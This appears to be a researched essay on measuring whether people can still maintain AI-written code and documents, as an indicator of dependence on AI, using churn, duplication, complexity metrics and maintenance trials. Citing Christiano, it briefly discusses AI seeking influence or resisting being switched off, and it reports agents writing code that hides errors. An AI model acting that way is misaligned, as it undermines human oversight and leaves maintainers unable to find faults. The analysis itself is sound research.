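# Whether people can still understand and maintain what AI produces, as a measure of growing dependence on AI

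## What the indicator claims and the terms it needs

One measure of how much people depend on AI is how well they can understand and maintain what it produces. AI systems now write much of the world's new software and a growing share of its documents, mathematical proofs and working procedures. Somebody has to correct and adapt this work later. If people can no longer do that without AI, switching the AI off is more disruptive than it used to be, whether or not any AI system has a goal of staying on.

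Suppose a company sells software by subscription, and on the last night of each month a billing service calculates what every customer owes. A coding agent wrote the service. Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code across several files with little human input. One engineer skimmed the code, saw that the tests passed and approved it. Eight months later, the service starts charging customers twice if they changed plan mid-month. The agent's provider has an outage that day, no other AI is available, and three engineers have until midnight to find the fault.

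### The terms, tried on the billing fault

An *artifact* is anything produced that others must later use or change, such as the billing service, a document, a proof or a written procedure. Its *legibility* is how readily a competent person can work out, from the artifact itself, what it does and why. The "why" is often harder to work out. An engineer may see at once that the program rounds up in one place and down in another, but not know whether a tax rule requires this or the agent just happened to write it that way.

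*Comprehension* is how well the people responsible for an artifact understand it. It can differ from legibility in either direction. Suppose the billing code is tidy, but nobody has looked at it since it was approved. The engineers spend a couple of hours reading it and probably finish the fix by midnight. If the code is a tangle, but one of the three has been patching it since spring and knows exactly where plan changes go, she fixes it in twenty minutes. A tool that scored only the text would rank the tidy code first, which would be wrong that night but right if she were on holiday.

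*Maintainability* is how effectively and efficiently a stated maintainer, human or AI, can correct, improve or adapt an artifact. The international software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) defines it as the capability of a product "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency", as quoted by arc42, a reference site for software architects. An older version of the standard, described on the iso25000.com page *Maintainability*, divides maintainability into parts. One of them, analysability, covers how well somebody can assess the effect of an intended change, and is the closest official term to legibility.

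Whether software meets the definition depends on who its "intended maintainers" are. The examples in the definition's notes are all people (support specialists, business staff and end users), but nothing in the definition excludes a machine. If a company decides that its coding agent is the intended maintainer, its billing service can easily meet the standard even though no employee is able to alter it. So any claim about maintainability is incomplete unless it names the maintainer. Kazman and colleagues make a similar point about human staff in a technical report that arc42 quotes. They measure maintainability as the work a change requires, and add that the result may depend on who does the work and how skilled they are.

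Another note to the definition allows maintainability to be read either as a capability inherent in the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they try to maintain it. Someone who takes the first reading will look for scores to compute from the code, while the second reading requires watching people work.

*Dependence* is the loss an organisation or society would suffer if it had to carry on without AI. Poor comprehension alone does not create it. If the company can send its invoices three days late and nobody minds, it depends very little on the agent, even though its staff understand nothing of the code. *Entrenchment* is dependence that has become so costly or slow to reverse that removing the AI is no longer practical. A company that could assign two engineers to learn the billing service in a month is dependent but not entrenched. A company that let its engineers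 go last year and has forty more services from the same agent would find its dependence much harder to reverse.

A billing service written by an AI agent keeps running after the agent is gone, because it is ordinary code. The trouble starts when someone has to change it. A firm could therefore cancel its AI subscription, see no ill effect for months and wrongly conclude that it had never been dependent. Such a firm loses the new work the AI would have done, as it would on giving up any productive tool. It can also lose the ability to change what the AI has already made. This second loss grows with the amount of AI-made work that nobody has read, and it is the one that measurements of maintainability can detect.

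### The claim as a chain

A number on its own is not yet an indicator. A draft vocabulary from ISO/IEC (2026) defines an indicator as a measure that estimates specified attributes and derives from a model, for the sake of some defined need for information. A count of AI-written lines therefore indicates nothing about dependence until somebody states the model that connects the two. The model here is a chain:

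1. AI produces more of the artifacts that people rely on.
2. People read and understand a smaller part of them.
3. Maintenance by people alone becomes slower, or fails more often.
4. Removing the AI costs more.

Output is the easiest link to measure directly, at least for software, because programmers keep a history of their changes. A *commit* is one recorded change to a codebase, with an author and a date. A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes submitted for review before joining the codebase. Both are easy to count, although separating the AI's share from the human share is harder. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gathers earlier results on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. Access to it also raised the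 weekly number of pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Copilot was mainly an autocompletion tool in those years, as *Beyond Code* (2025) points out, so the figures are a poor guide to how much code agents produce today. They also don't show how closely anybody read the additional code.

Reading code leaves hardly any trace. The billing service's history shows only that an engineer approved the pull request at 4.52 on a Thursday. To find out what she understood, somebody has to ask her or set her a problem that she can solve only if she understood the code. Comprehension can therefore be measured, but measuring it takes people's time, and few organisations have a record of it from before they began using agents.

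The third link can be measured directly by a trial in which people make a set of realistic changes without AI. The trial records how long they need and what share of the tasks they fail. The result is the *human-only maintenance cost*. Ordinary engineering practice already includes most of these measurements. The acceptance criteria that arc42 suggests for maintainable systems include the time to make representative changes, the rate at which changes fail, and the time to trace a defect to its cause. The trial adds only the condition that people work without AI.

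Nobody can measure the fourth link directly at full scale, because no country is going to switch off its AI as an experiment. Small removals of AI do occur, and researchers have studied them.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on the reasoning that people see how much their work depends on a tool only when it breaks down. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), which *Beyond Code* describes as the study closest to it among earlier work, used activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to measure how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected developers' productivity. Such interruptions show how much new work people lose without AI much better than they show whether people can still change existing work. A service whose code nobody has read usually won't need repair within four days, and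 at the time of Italy's ban, the code on developers' machines was still mostly written by humans.

Each link can also fail to lead to the next. Output can rise while comprehension holds steady, if a team uses the hours it saves to review code. Comprehension can fall without much harm if the code is clear enough for a newcomer to learn in an afternoon. Slow human maintenance does a company little harm during an outage if a rival provider's agent can take over, though this protects the company only against losing one supplier, and it still depends on AI. Anyone who argues straight from the amount of AI-written code to deepening dependence skips the two links where most of the doubt lies.

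### Where the concern comes from

Christiano (2019) described this worry in *What failure looks like*, before there were coding agents. The essay gives two ways people might lose control of a world full of AI. In the slower one, machine learning gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as profit or reported crime, and these goals drift away from what people wanted. For a while people notice and patch the measures. Then the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair directly, and repairs are also left to automated trial and error. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. This handover of repair work is, in effect, the step from the second link of the chain to the third, on the scale of a society.

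In Christiano's other route, AI systems seek influence, and society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. He doubts that unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large, deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines, which he warns might be very expensive. An outage on billing night can bring on the same expense, even if no AI is seeking influence.

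In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano separated two obstacles to taking work back from a vast AI workforce. The first is that "you don't have any other options", and the second is that the system could stop you. Maintainability concerns only the first. It is an *intent-free indicator*, meaning that people can measure it and act on the result without assuming that any AI has a goal of staying in place, but it gives no warning of an AI that resists.

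In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that the slow route would not last long because its halfway stages are unstable. He argued that people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who had already lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano granted that the slow period could seem quite brief to an onlooker. If they are right, the indicator's readings are most useful early, while there is still time to act on them, and a yearly survey might be too slow.

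Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the fullest argument that people can lose their influence without any AI scheming. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people exercise explicit control when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. People also have implicit control, because these systems need human labour and thought to function and so cannot neglect people too badly. In their view, this is easy to miss because nobody has seen the world without it. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken. Systems that already reward some harmful outcomes pursue them more effectively, and problems in one system spread to others, as when companies turn economic power into political influence. On their argument, humanity ends up unable to command resources or affect outcomes,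 and every step towards that can come from people and institutions following their own incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with society ceasing to need people, whereas the billing case is about people coming to need AI. Maintenance can involve both. Once no employee can alter the billing service, the company needs the agent more and its engineers less, and it has less reason to train new ones. In Kulveit and colleagues' general account of that last effect, firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, which hastens the takeover.

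Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that little measurement supports it. One open question they list is how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Their proposals include requiring AI outputs to meet high standards of human understandability and tracking the complexity of legislation as a possible gauge. Evidence about codebases would test one step in this argument, the loss of human ability to take part, but it could not show that states or markets have stopped serving people.

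*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) comes closest to describing the chain itself. It describes how competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, the resulting pace requires still more AI, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and shutting the AI down becomes increasingly disruptive. The paper compares the outcome to a power grid, which no country can shut down without immense disruption. The comparison is fair, but dependence alone is a weak reason for alarm. Countries can live with their dependence on electricity partly because they keep engineers who can repair the grid. The supply of people who can repair AI-written artifacts is in doubt.

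### Reversible in law, reversible in practice

The company with the billing fault owns the code and can cancel its contract with the agent's provider by email. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI-related catastrophes might unfold, argue that formal powers like these guarantee very little. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system yet find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. For them, it matters whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not just whether the organisation has a nominal right to withdraw it.

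Sienicki and Sienicki treat the practical ability to intervene as a function of six factors: how well people can locate the process, how much of its behaviour they can observe, whether anyone has effective authority to act, whether they can isolate or interrupt the components, how heavily important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback capacity exists. On billing night the company does well on authority and interruption. It fails on dependence and fallback, since invoices depend on the service and the only fallback is three people who have never read it. The six factors form a checklist, with no scale for any of them and no rule for combining them. Human-only maintenance cost would give the fallback factor a number, at least for one artifact.

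The same analysis gives reasons not to read too much into a bad result. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can all reduce the harm from an interruption, so delegation does not inevitably lead to entrenchment. Meaningful human control also does not require people to understand every component of an infrastructure. Most drivers could not rebuild a gearbox, which is not a problem as long as enough mechanics can. The practical test for the company is therefore only whether somebody it can reach could make an ordinary change to the billing service, without AI, before the next invoices go out.

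### The measurements, from cheapest to most telling

Version history is the easiest source to examine, and researchers can use it to study thousands of codebases. It shows *churn*, the share of newly written lines that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards, often within two weeks, and signs of copying and reuse. But a line may survive because it is good or because people are afraid to change it, and the history looks the same in both cases.

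*Static metrics*, scores that a tool computes from the text of code without running it, come closer to measuring legibility. They are only as trustworthy as their record of predicting real maintenance work, and they don't show who has read the code. Tracking who later changes AI-written files can show that agents now do most of the maintenance, but a team that leaves maintenance to an agent may still be able to do it.

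Testing the people responsible for a system directly measures how well they understand it. It also measures their *cognitive debt*, the gap between what they understand of the system and what they need to understand to work on it. But explaining a system is easier than repairing it under pressure, and only a trial of maintenance without AI measures the ability to repair. Such trials are expensive, so they tend to be small and short, and they often use code that is new to the participants. The cost of removing AI from a whole organisation can only be inferred from their results.

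All these tests need to be adapted for documents, proofs and procedures, because most of the tools were designed for code. A contract may have no commits to count, and a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no mathematician can follow it.

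## Reading churn, duplication and reuse from version history

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a system that records the exact lines each commit changed. This history often goes back to before anyone on the team used AI. Analysts use it to measure churn, how much code repeats other code, and how much existing code people rearrange to reuse it.

### Computing churn, duplicated blocks and moved lines

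Suppose the agent adds 1,000 non-blank lines to the billing service in March. To compute churn, an analyst checks each one two weeks after it was added. If somebody has changed or deleted 55 of the lines by then, churn is 55 ÷ 1,000, or 5.5%.

The result depends on what the analyst divides by. If March's commits changed 2,500 lines in all, counting deletions, small edits and moves as well as new lines, dividing by that total gives churn of 2.2% for the same 55 lines. The result also depends on when the two weeks begin. Mistakes that an agent puts into the shared codebase and corrects there add to churn, but the same mistakes may add nothing if the agent corrects them before anybody merges its pull request.

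The analyst finds duplicated blocks by searching for runs of matching lines, often five or more, in more than one place. If the agent wrote the same twelve-line sales-tax calculation into the code for invoices and the code for refunds, that is one duplicated block. Programmers call these copies clones. Clones make maintenance harder because a change to one copy usually has to be made in the others too. *An Empirical Analysis of Git Commit Logs* (2024) adds that removing clones is sometimes impossible or unwise because of the programming language or the system's design.

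Moved lines are lines that a commit cuts from one place and pastes, unchanged, into another. An engineer who notices the two tax calculations might move one into a shared file and delete the other, so that invoices and refunds use the same code. The history then shows twelve moved lines and twelve deleted ones. This is called refactoring, which means changing how code is organised but not what it does. Of the three measures, moved lines come closest to measuring comprehension, because it is hard to merge two pieces of code without first seeing that they do the same job.

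### GitClear's counts, 2020 to 2025

The best-known series comes from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics to software managers. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) sorted 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 by type of change. The technology news site DevClass reported that about two thirds of the lines came from private companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, and the rest from open-source projects. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023, while moved lines fell from 25.0% of all changes to 16.9% and copy-pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%.

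GitClear benefits when managers worry about these numbers. The 2024 report recommends analytics tools, including its own. A public note by GitClear (2025) lists ways to frame the next year's findings, such as "The year that copy/paste won". But the company publishes enough raw data for others to check some of its work.

An online draft of GitClear's 2024 report, *Coding on Copilot*, includes the counts behind the percentages. The counts show that GitClear divides churned lines by all changed lines, so its 5.5% doesn't measure the same thing as the 55 in 1,000 in the billing example, although the report's abstract reads as if it does. Dividing churned lines by the lines GitClear classes as added gives churn of 8.5% in 2020 and 13.1% in 2023. This is a rise of 54% instead of 66%, because added lines made up a growing share of all changed lines.

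GitClear recorded 9.04 million moved lines in both 2021 and 2023. Their share of all changed lines fell by almost a third because the total grew by 46%. The sample also grew, from 643 codebases to 1,294 and from about 17,600 contributors to 21,700, so the average number of lines each contributor moved fell from 515 to about 417 a year. Some of that 19% drop may reflect which codebases joined the sample.

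None of this shows that AI is the cause. Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the spread of Copilot, but they had to assume how widely developers used Copilot each year (0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Almost anything else that rose steadily over those years would correlate with churn about as well.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines and to the end of 2024. Copy-pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Moved lines fell from about 25% of changes in 2021 to below 10%. In *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, Bowley noted a 44% drop in a single year and added that layoffs at technology companies over the same period might explain part of the decline. Teams that lose engineers have less time to tidy their code, whether or not they use AI.

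*3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a set of LeadDev slides on GitClear's data, gives later figures. The table puts them beside those from the 2024 report. All are percentages of changed lines.

| Source | Year of the changes | Churn | Moved | Copy-pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Kloster | 2020 | 3.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Harding and Kloster | 2021 | 3.6 | 24.8 | 8.4 |
| Harding and Kloster | 2022 | 4.0 | 20.5 | 9.4 |
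| Harding and Kloster | 2023 | 5.5 | 16.9 | 10.5 |
| LeadDev | 2022 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| LeadDev | 2025 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 |

The two sources give different figures for churn in 2022, so their data don't belong on one graph. Combining them would suggest that churn fell between 2023 and 2025, but the slides show that it has risen by about half since 2022.

GitClear's forecasts have been too pessimistic. Harding and Kloster projected churn of 7.1% for 2024, using a curve that one of OpenAI's models had fitted to the earlier years. The slides put churn at 5.1% a year later. Fenton, in *What's Missing With AI-Generated Code?*, repeated a prediction that moved lines would fall to little more than 3% of changes in 2025, less than half of what the slides show. Projections like these can easily be mistaken for measurements. The software vendor Larridin gives 7.1% as the churn rate for 2025 and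 credits GitClear's research, but that figure was the forecast for 2024.

### Comparing heavy AI users with everyone else

The yearly series cannot separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed between 2020 and 2025, because GitClear did not know which developers were using AI. By late 2025, it could get usage data directly from the makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used this data to compare 2,172 developer-weeks of work at commercial teams between September and December 2025. Heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code (substantive changes that last) as non-users. They also churned far more code. Regular users changed or deleted 87 recently written lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users.

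Most of the gap in output reflects who uses AI. Harding points out that senior engineers and start-ups tend to adopt it early, and the median start-up developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large enterprise. People may also use AI more in weeks when they are already getting a lot done. To remove some of these differences, he compared regular users' output with their own in the same week a year earlier. It had risen by about 25%, whereas regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users.

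The ninefold gap in churn has the same weakness, since it also compares different people. Correcting for this would require data on the same developers' churn before they used AI, or a trial that gives AI to some developers at random. Dividing churn by output helps a little. Per unit of durable code, regular users churned about 2.3 times as much as non-users, while power users, the heaviest AI users, churned about 1.4 times as much. The lower figure for power users may be chance, since there were few of them, but wasted code does not seem to simply increase with AI use.

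Harding leaves to later research the questions of whether high churn goes with more defects and whether code by heavy AI users takes longer to change afterwards. Without those answers, the figures link AI use to churn but don't show whether churn is related to maintainability.

### The 2026 study and the signs of levelling off

GitClear's next study, with the software company GitKraken, covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that about a quarter of all commits were AI-assisted. Duplicated blocks were up 81% from the years before AI, and moved lines were down 70%. Changes to code untouched for more than a year had fallen 74% since 2023. New commits also made 35% fewer calls to other functions, which suggests that developers and their agents were building less on existing code.

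GitClear also found 47% more code that hides errors, which bears more directly on legibility. Such code might, for instance, catch a failure without dealing with its cause. If the billing service cannot look up a customer's tax rate, it might charge no tax and carry on. Engineers who investigate later have no error message to start from, and they cannot easily tell whether somebody added the error handling for a reason or the agent added it to keep the program from stopping.

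Some of the trends may be levelling off. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication had not increased as much and that churn had risen "only somewhat". He was more worried about how little attention old code now gets.

The amount of churned code can rise steeply even if the churn rate stays steady. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by April 2026, a pace of 14 billion a year. If churn stayed at 5% and commits stayed the same size, there would be fourteen times as many lines that churned and also fourteen times as many that survived their first two weeks, any of which a person might one day need to read.

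### How much duplication has risen

Accounts of the 2025 report disagree on whether duplication rose fourfold or eightfold. The eightfold figure comes from LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), which reports that blocks of five or more lines that repeat nearby code became eight times as frequent during 2024, and were ten times as common as two years before. The fourfold figure comes from GitClear's headline, "4x more code cloning", on the page that introduces the report. The page charts cloned blocks by year, so this figure also seems to count blocks, but the figure has no stated starting year.

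The share of changed lines that were copy-pasted rose much less. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts it at 8% in 2021 and 18% in 2025, slightly more than double. Harding and Kloster explain that this counts only lines repeated within a single commit, so it misses code that an agent copies from its own earlier commits.

The 81% in the 2026 study is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it also counts runs of five or more repeated lines. If such blocks became eight times as frequent in 2024, most of that increase must have disappeared by 2026, yet Harding describes only slower growth. A change in the sample or the counting rule is a more likely explanation. Duplication rose in all the reports, but a multiple is hard to interpret without the years and the unit it refers to.

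### What academic studies of repositories add

When a coding agent writes a new function that does the same thing as an existing one in different words, a search for identical lines misses it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to a single Python project, crewAI, some by people and some by coding agents. The researchers used a language model for code to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for functions that do similar things. For every new function, they found the closest match already in the codebase, scored by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way). Each pull request received the score of its most redundant function. Before scoring, they used a refactoring detection tool to remove functions that had only been moved or renamed, because these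 would look like perfect copies.

The average similarity score was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's, a ratio of 1.87. A score of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, agents and people added about the same number of lines and their complexity scores hardly differed, so the difference in reuse would not have shown up in the usual metrics.

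Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Reviewers showed less anger and disgust towards agents' pull requests than towards people's, and more neutral or joyful reactions. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they miss redundant code. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a program than at a colleague. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. A direct test would be to plant duplicated functions in pull requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

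In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual faults instead. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and after each of 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools across 6,299 public codebases. This let them attribute every new fault to the commit that introduced it. About 9% of the commits introduced faults, 484,366 in total. Nearly nine tenths of the faults were "code smells", such as unused variables or overly broad error handling, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

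The AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the faults they could follow to the latest version of the code were still there. Faults more than nine months old remained slightly more often (22.8%) than those under three months old (21.3%), which suggests that teams were not steadily working through the backlog. The study has no matching figure for human commits, so it cannot show whether faults from AI last unusually long, and it covers only commits that carry an explicit mark of an AI tool. A fault can also disappear from the count because somebody rewrote the code around it, which takes much less understanding than finding and repairing it.

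### Why the same reading can mean opposite things

Two of the cases that Liu and colleagues describe show that churn can count a trivial fault and miss a serious one. In one project, Claude added an unused variable, and the maintainer removed it the next day, within the two-week window for churn. In another, the coding agent Devin wrote code that used an undefined variable, which made the program fail whenever that code ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, too late to count as churn.

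High churn can be healthy. When an agent can rewrite code in ten minutes, engineers ask for better versions of clumsy first drafts they would once have kept. Prototypes churn because people write them to find out what they want, and a customer who changes her mind about an invoice's layout causes churn however good the code was. Harding also notes that churn has many causes, though he still treats it as the largest risk in his data.

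Low churn is harder to interpret, because lines also survive when people are afraid to change them. That case matters most for dependence, but judged by churn alone it looks like the best possible result. Nobody changed the billing service in the eight months before the double charges, so its churn was zero.

Duplication affects human and AI maintainers differently. If a program has five copies of a tax calculation, a person may fix four and overlook the fifth, while an agent can search the whole codebase and update every copy in a minute. Growing duplication could therefore make maintenance harder for people but hardly any harder with AI, which would deepen dependence on AI. Duplication may also make code easier to understand in places, because a function that contains everything it needs can be easier to read than one that calls six others in different files.

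Moved lines used to be good evidence that a person had read the old code, because a person had to move them. An agent can now reorganise an entire codebase overnight, which would raise the moved-line figure and might leave the engineers no longer knowing where things are.

### Using history to decide where to look

These measures are most useful as a low-effort way to choose what to examine more closely. A company with forty services can compute all three for every service each quarter and compare each service with its own past. This avoids some of the selection problem, because start-ups, senior engineers and old codebases have different normal levels. A change in a service's staff or purpose can still make the comparison misleading. The company should keep the definitions fixed and record raw counts beside percentages, or it may mistake growth in new code for a sharp drop in the tidying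 of existing code.

Suppose the analysis flags three services. In the first, churn has tripled since the spring, and the team quickly explains that it is trying out a new design. In the second, the same currency conversion appears in five places, and an engineer can merge the copies in an afternoon. The third, a billing service, is flagged because an agent wrote thousands of its lines and nobody has changed any of them since. The version history cannot show whether an engineer could change those lines now, so the company has to ask one to try.

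## Scoring complexity and checking the scores against real maintenance work

The company can have a tool score the billing service's code before it takes an engineer off other work to try changing it. Static metrics take little computation, and a manager can track them weekly on a dashboard. They are worth tracking only if people or agents have more trouble changing code with worse scores.

### Counting branches, nesting and symbols

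Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. A tool usually starts at 1 and adds 1 for every place where the program can go two ways, such as a condition or a loop. McCabe suggested a limit of 10 per function.

This function works out what a customer owes for the month:

```python
def monthly_charge(customer):
    total = 0
    for plan in customer.plans:
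        if plan.active:
            total += plan.price
    return total
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 3: 1 to start with, 1 for the loop and 1 for the condition.

Cognitive complexity is meant to score how hard a function is to follow. The rules come from Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, and Campbell explains them in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*. The score starts at 0. Each structure that interrupts reading from top to bottom adds 1, plus 1 for each level of nesting it is in. The loop above adds 1 and the condition adds 2 because it is inside the loop, so this score is also 3.

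Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity scores often differ. Campbell compares a function that adds up prime numbers with one that turns a number into a word. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The prime function has a condition inside two loops and a jump back to the outer one, which gives it a cognitive complexity of 7. The word function is a flat list of cases and scores 1. A widely used checker, LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, flags functions with a cognitive complexity above 25 by default.

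Halstead volume measures how much there is to read in a piece of code. It is N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of different ones. The line `total = total + price` has two operators and three operands, so N is 5. Because `total` appears twice, n is 4, and the volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10.

Here is the billing function again, as a hurried programmer or a careless agent might have written it:

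```python
def calc(c):
    r = 0
    for x in c.items:
        if x.flag:
            r += x.amt
    return r
```

All three scores are the same as before, because none of them depends on names. But an engineer now has to search the rest of the service for whatever sets `flag`, because these six lines don't show which plans it marks. If it marks every plan the customer used during the month, anyone who switched plans pays for both.

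### CodeHealth and the evidence behind it

The software company CodeScene sells a tool that gives each file of code a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), the tool looks for code smells (25 kinds in Python), such as deeply nested logic, duplicated code and functions that take too many inputs, and bases the score on their number and severity. CodeScene calls a file healthy at 9 or above and puts files below 4 in its worst category.

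CodeHealth has more evidence behind it than most such scores, though much of that evidence comes from people who work at CodeScene, including Borg and Tornhill. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier studies. In 39 commercial codebases, files with low scores took considerably longer to develop and had more defects. Reported problems also took longer to fix in low-scoring code, particularly for developers who had written little of it themselves, as is true of every engineer working on AI-written code that nobody has read.

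Borg and colleagues also tested whether AI has trouble with the same code. They asked models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions and then ran each program's tests. Five mid-sized models all broke healthy programs less often than the rest. The best of them, Qwen, broke 19% of healthy programs and 28% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model working as an agent in Claude Code broke about 5% of either kind. The two Claude comparisons used only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a small effect.

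Tangled code, like duplicated code, may therefore hinder strong AI less than it hinders people. But agents still cost more to run on it, because AI providers charge by the amount of text processed. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests, the agents processed 3.5–6.1% less text with each extra point of CodeHealth. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size, so much of the extra cost may simply come from reading long files.

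Like the simpler scores, CodeHealth misses improvements in naming. Claude Code mostly renamed variables to match their purpose and tidied the layout, and its changes did not affect the score in well over half of the programs. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers found defects faster when variables had suitable names. An agent could rename `calc` back to `monthly_charge` and save the next engineer an hour without raising the score.

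### Projects before and after they adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used static metrics to estimate how adopting Cursor, an AI code editor, affects whole projects. They found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor and dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but no such file. They then used the matched projects, and adopters that had not yet switched, to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all projects alike, but not the effects of changes that happened only to the adopters, such as the arrival of a lead developer who prefers both Cursor and more complex code.

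*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous coding agents. It separated projects where agents were the first visible AI tool from those that already used an AI editor. The table gives the average change after adoption. Starred figures are not statistically significant.

| Study | What the projects adopted | Static warnings | Cognitive complexity | Lines added per month |
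|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cursor | +30% | +42% | +29% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, as first AI tool | +18% | +35% | +77% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, after an AI editor | +19%* | +43% | −6%* |

The average for Cursor doesn't show how briefly output rose. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months, while the added warnings and complexity remained.

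These are totals for each codebase, so a project that doubles in size will usually have more complexity and more warnings even if its code is no worse. He and colleagues ran a second analysis that allowed for growth and found a 9% rise in complexity and no clear effect on warnings. Most of the 42% rise therefore seems to come from the added code. Someone maintaining the code by hand still has more to read, but the 42% figure does not mean that each function became that much harder to follow.

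The extra complexity probably wasn't the main reason the speed gain vanished either. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain, far more than the increase they observed. They think many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less. If so, the slowdown is weak evidence that AI-written code had become hard to work on.

The agent results have a similar weakness. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was above the prediction two months before they first used an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the rise.

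How a team uses its agents also seems to matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects by how much written guidance for AI tools they keep in the codebase. After they adopted agents, complexity rose by 53% in projects with the least guidance and by 27% in the others, though teams that write such guidance may be more careful in general. The choice of agent may matter too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents, along with comparable human ones, and found that projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people.

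### How code degrades as agents extend it

Projects on GitHub mix human and AI work, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents working alone. It covers 15 models and 36 programming problems, which are divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets a new requirement and its own earlier code, but can't see its earlier reasoning or the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, so an agent that designed the tool only for Python has to rewrite much of it.

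The researchers measured how far complexity piles up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has nine small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, so the nine have a combined mass of 144. A tenth function with 144 lines and a complexity of 12 has a mass of 12 × √144 = 144. Only the tenth function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 144 / 288 = 50%.

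Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one helper function and call it seven times.

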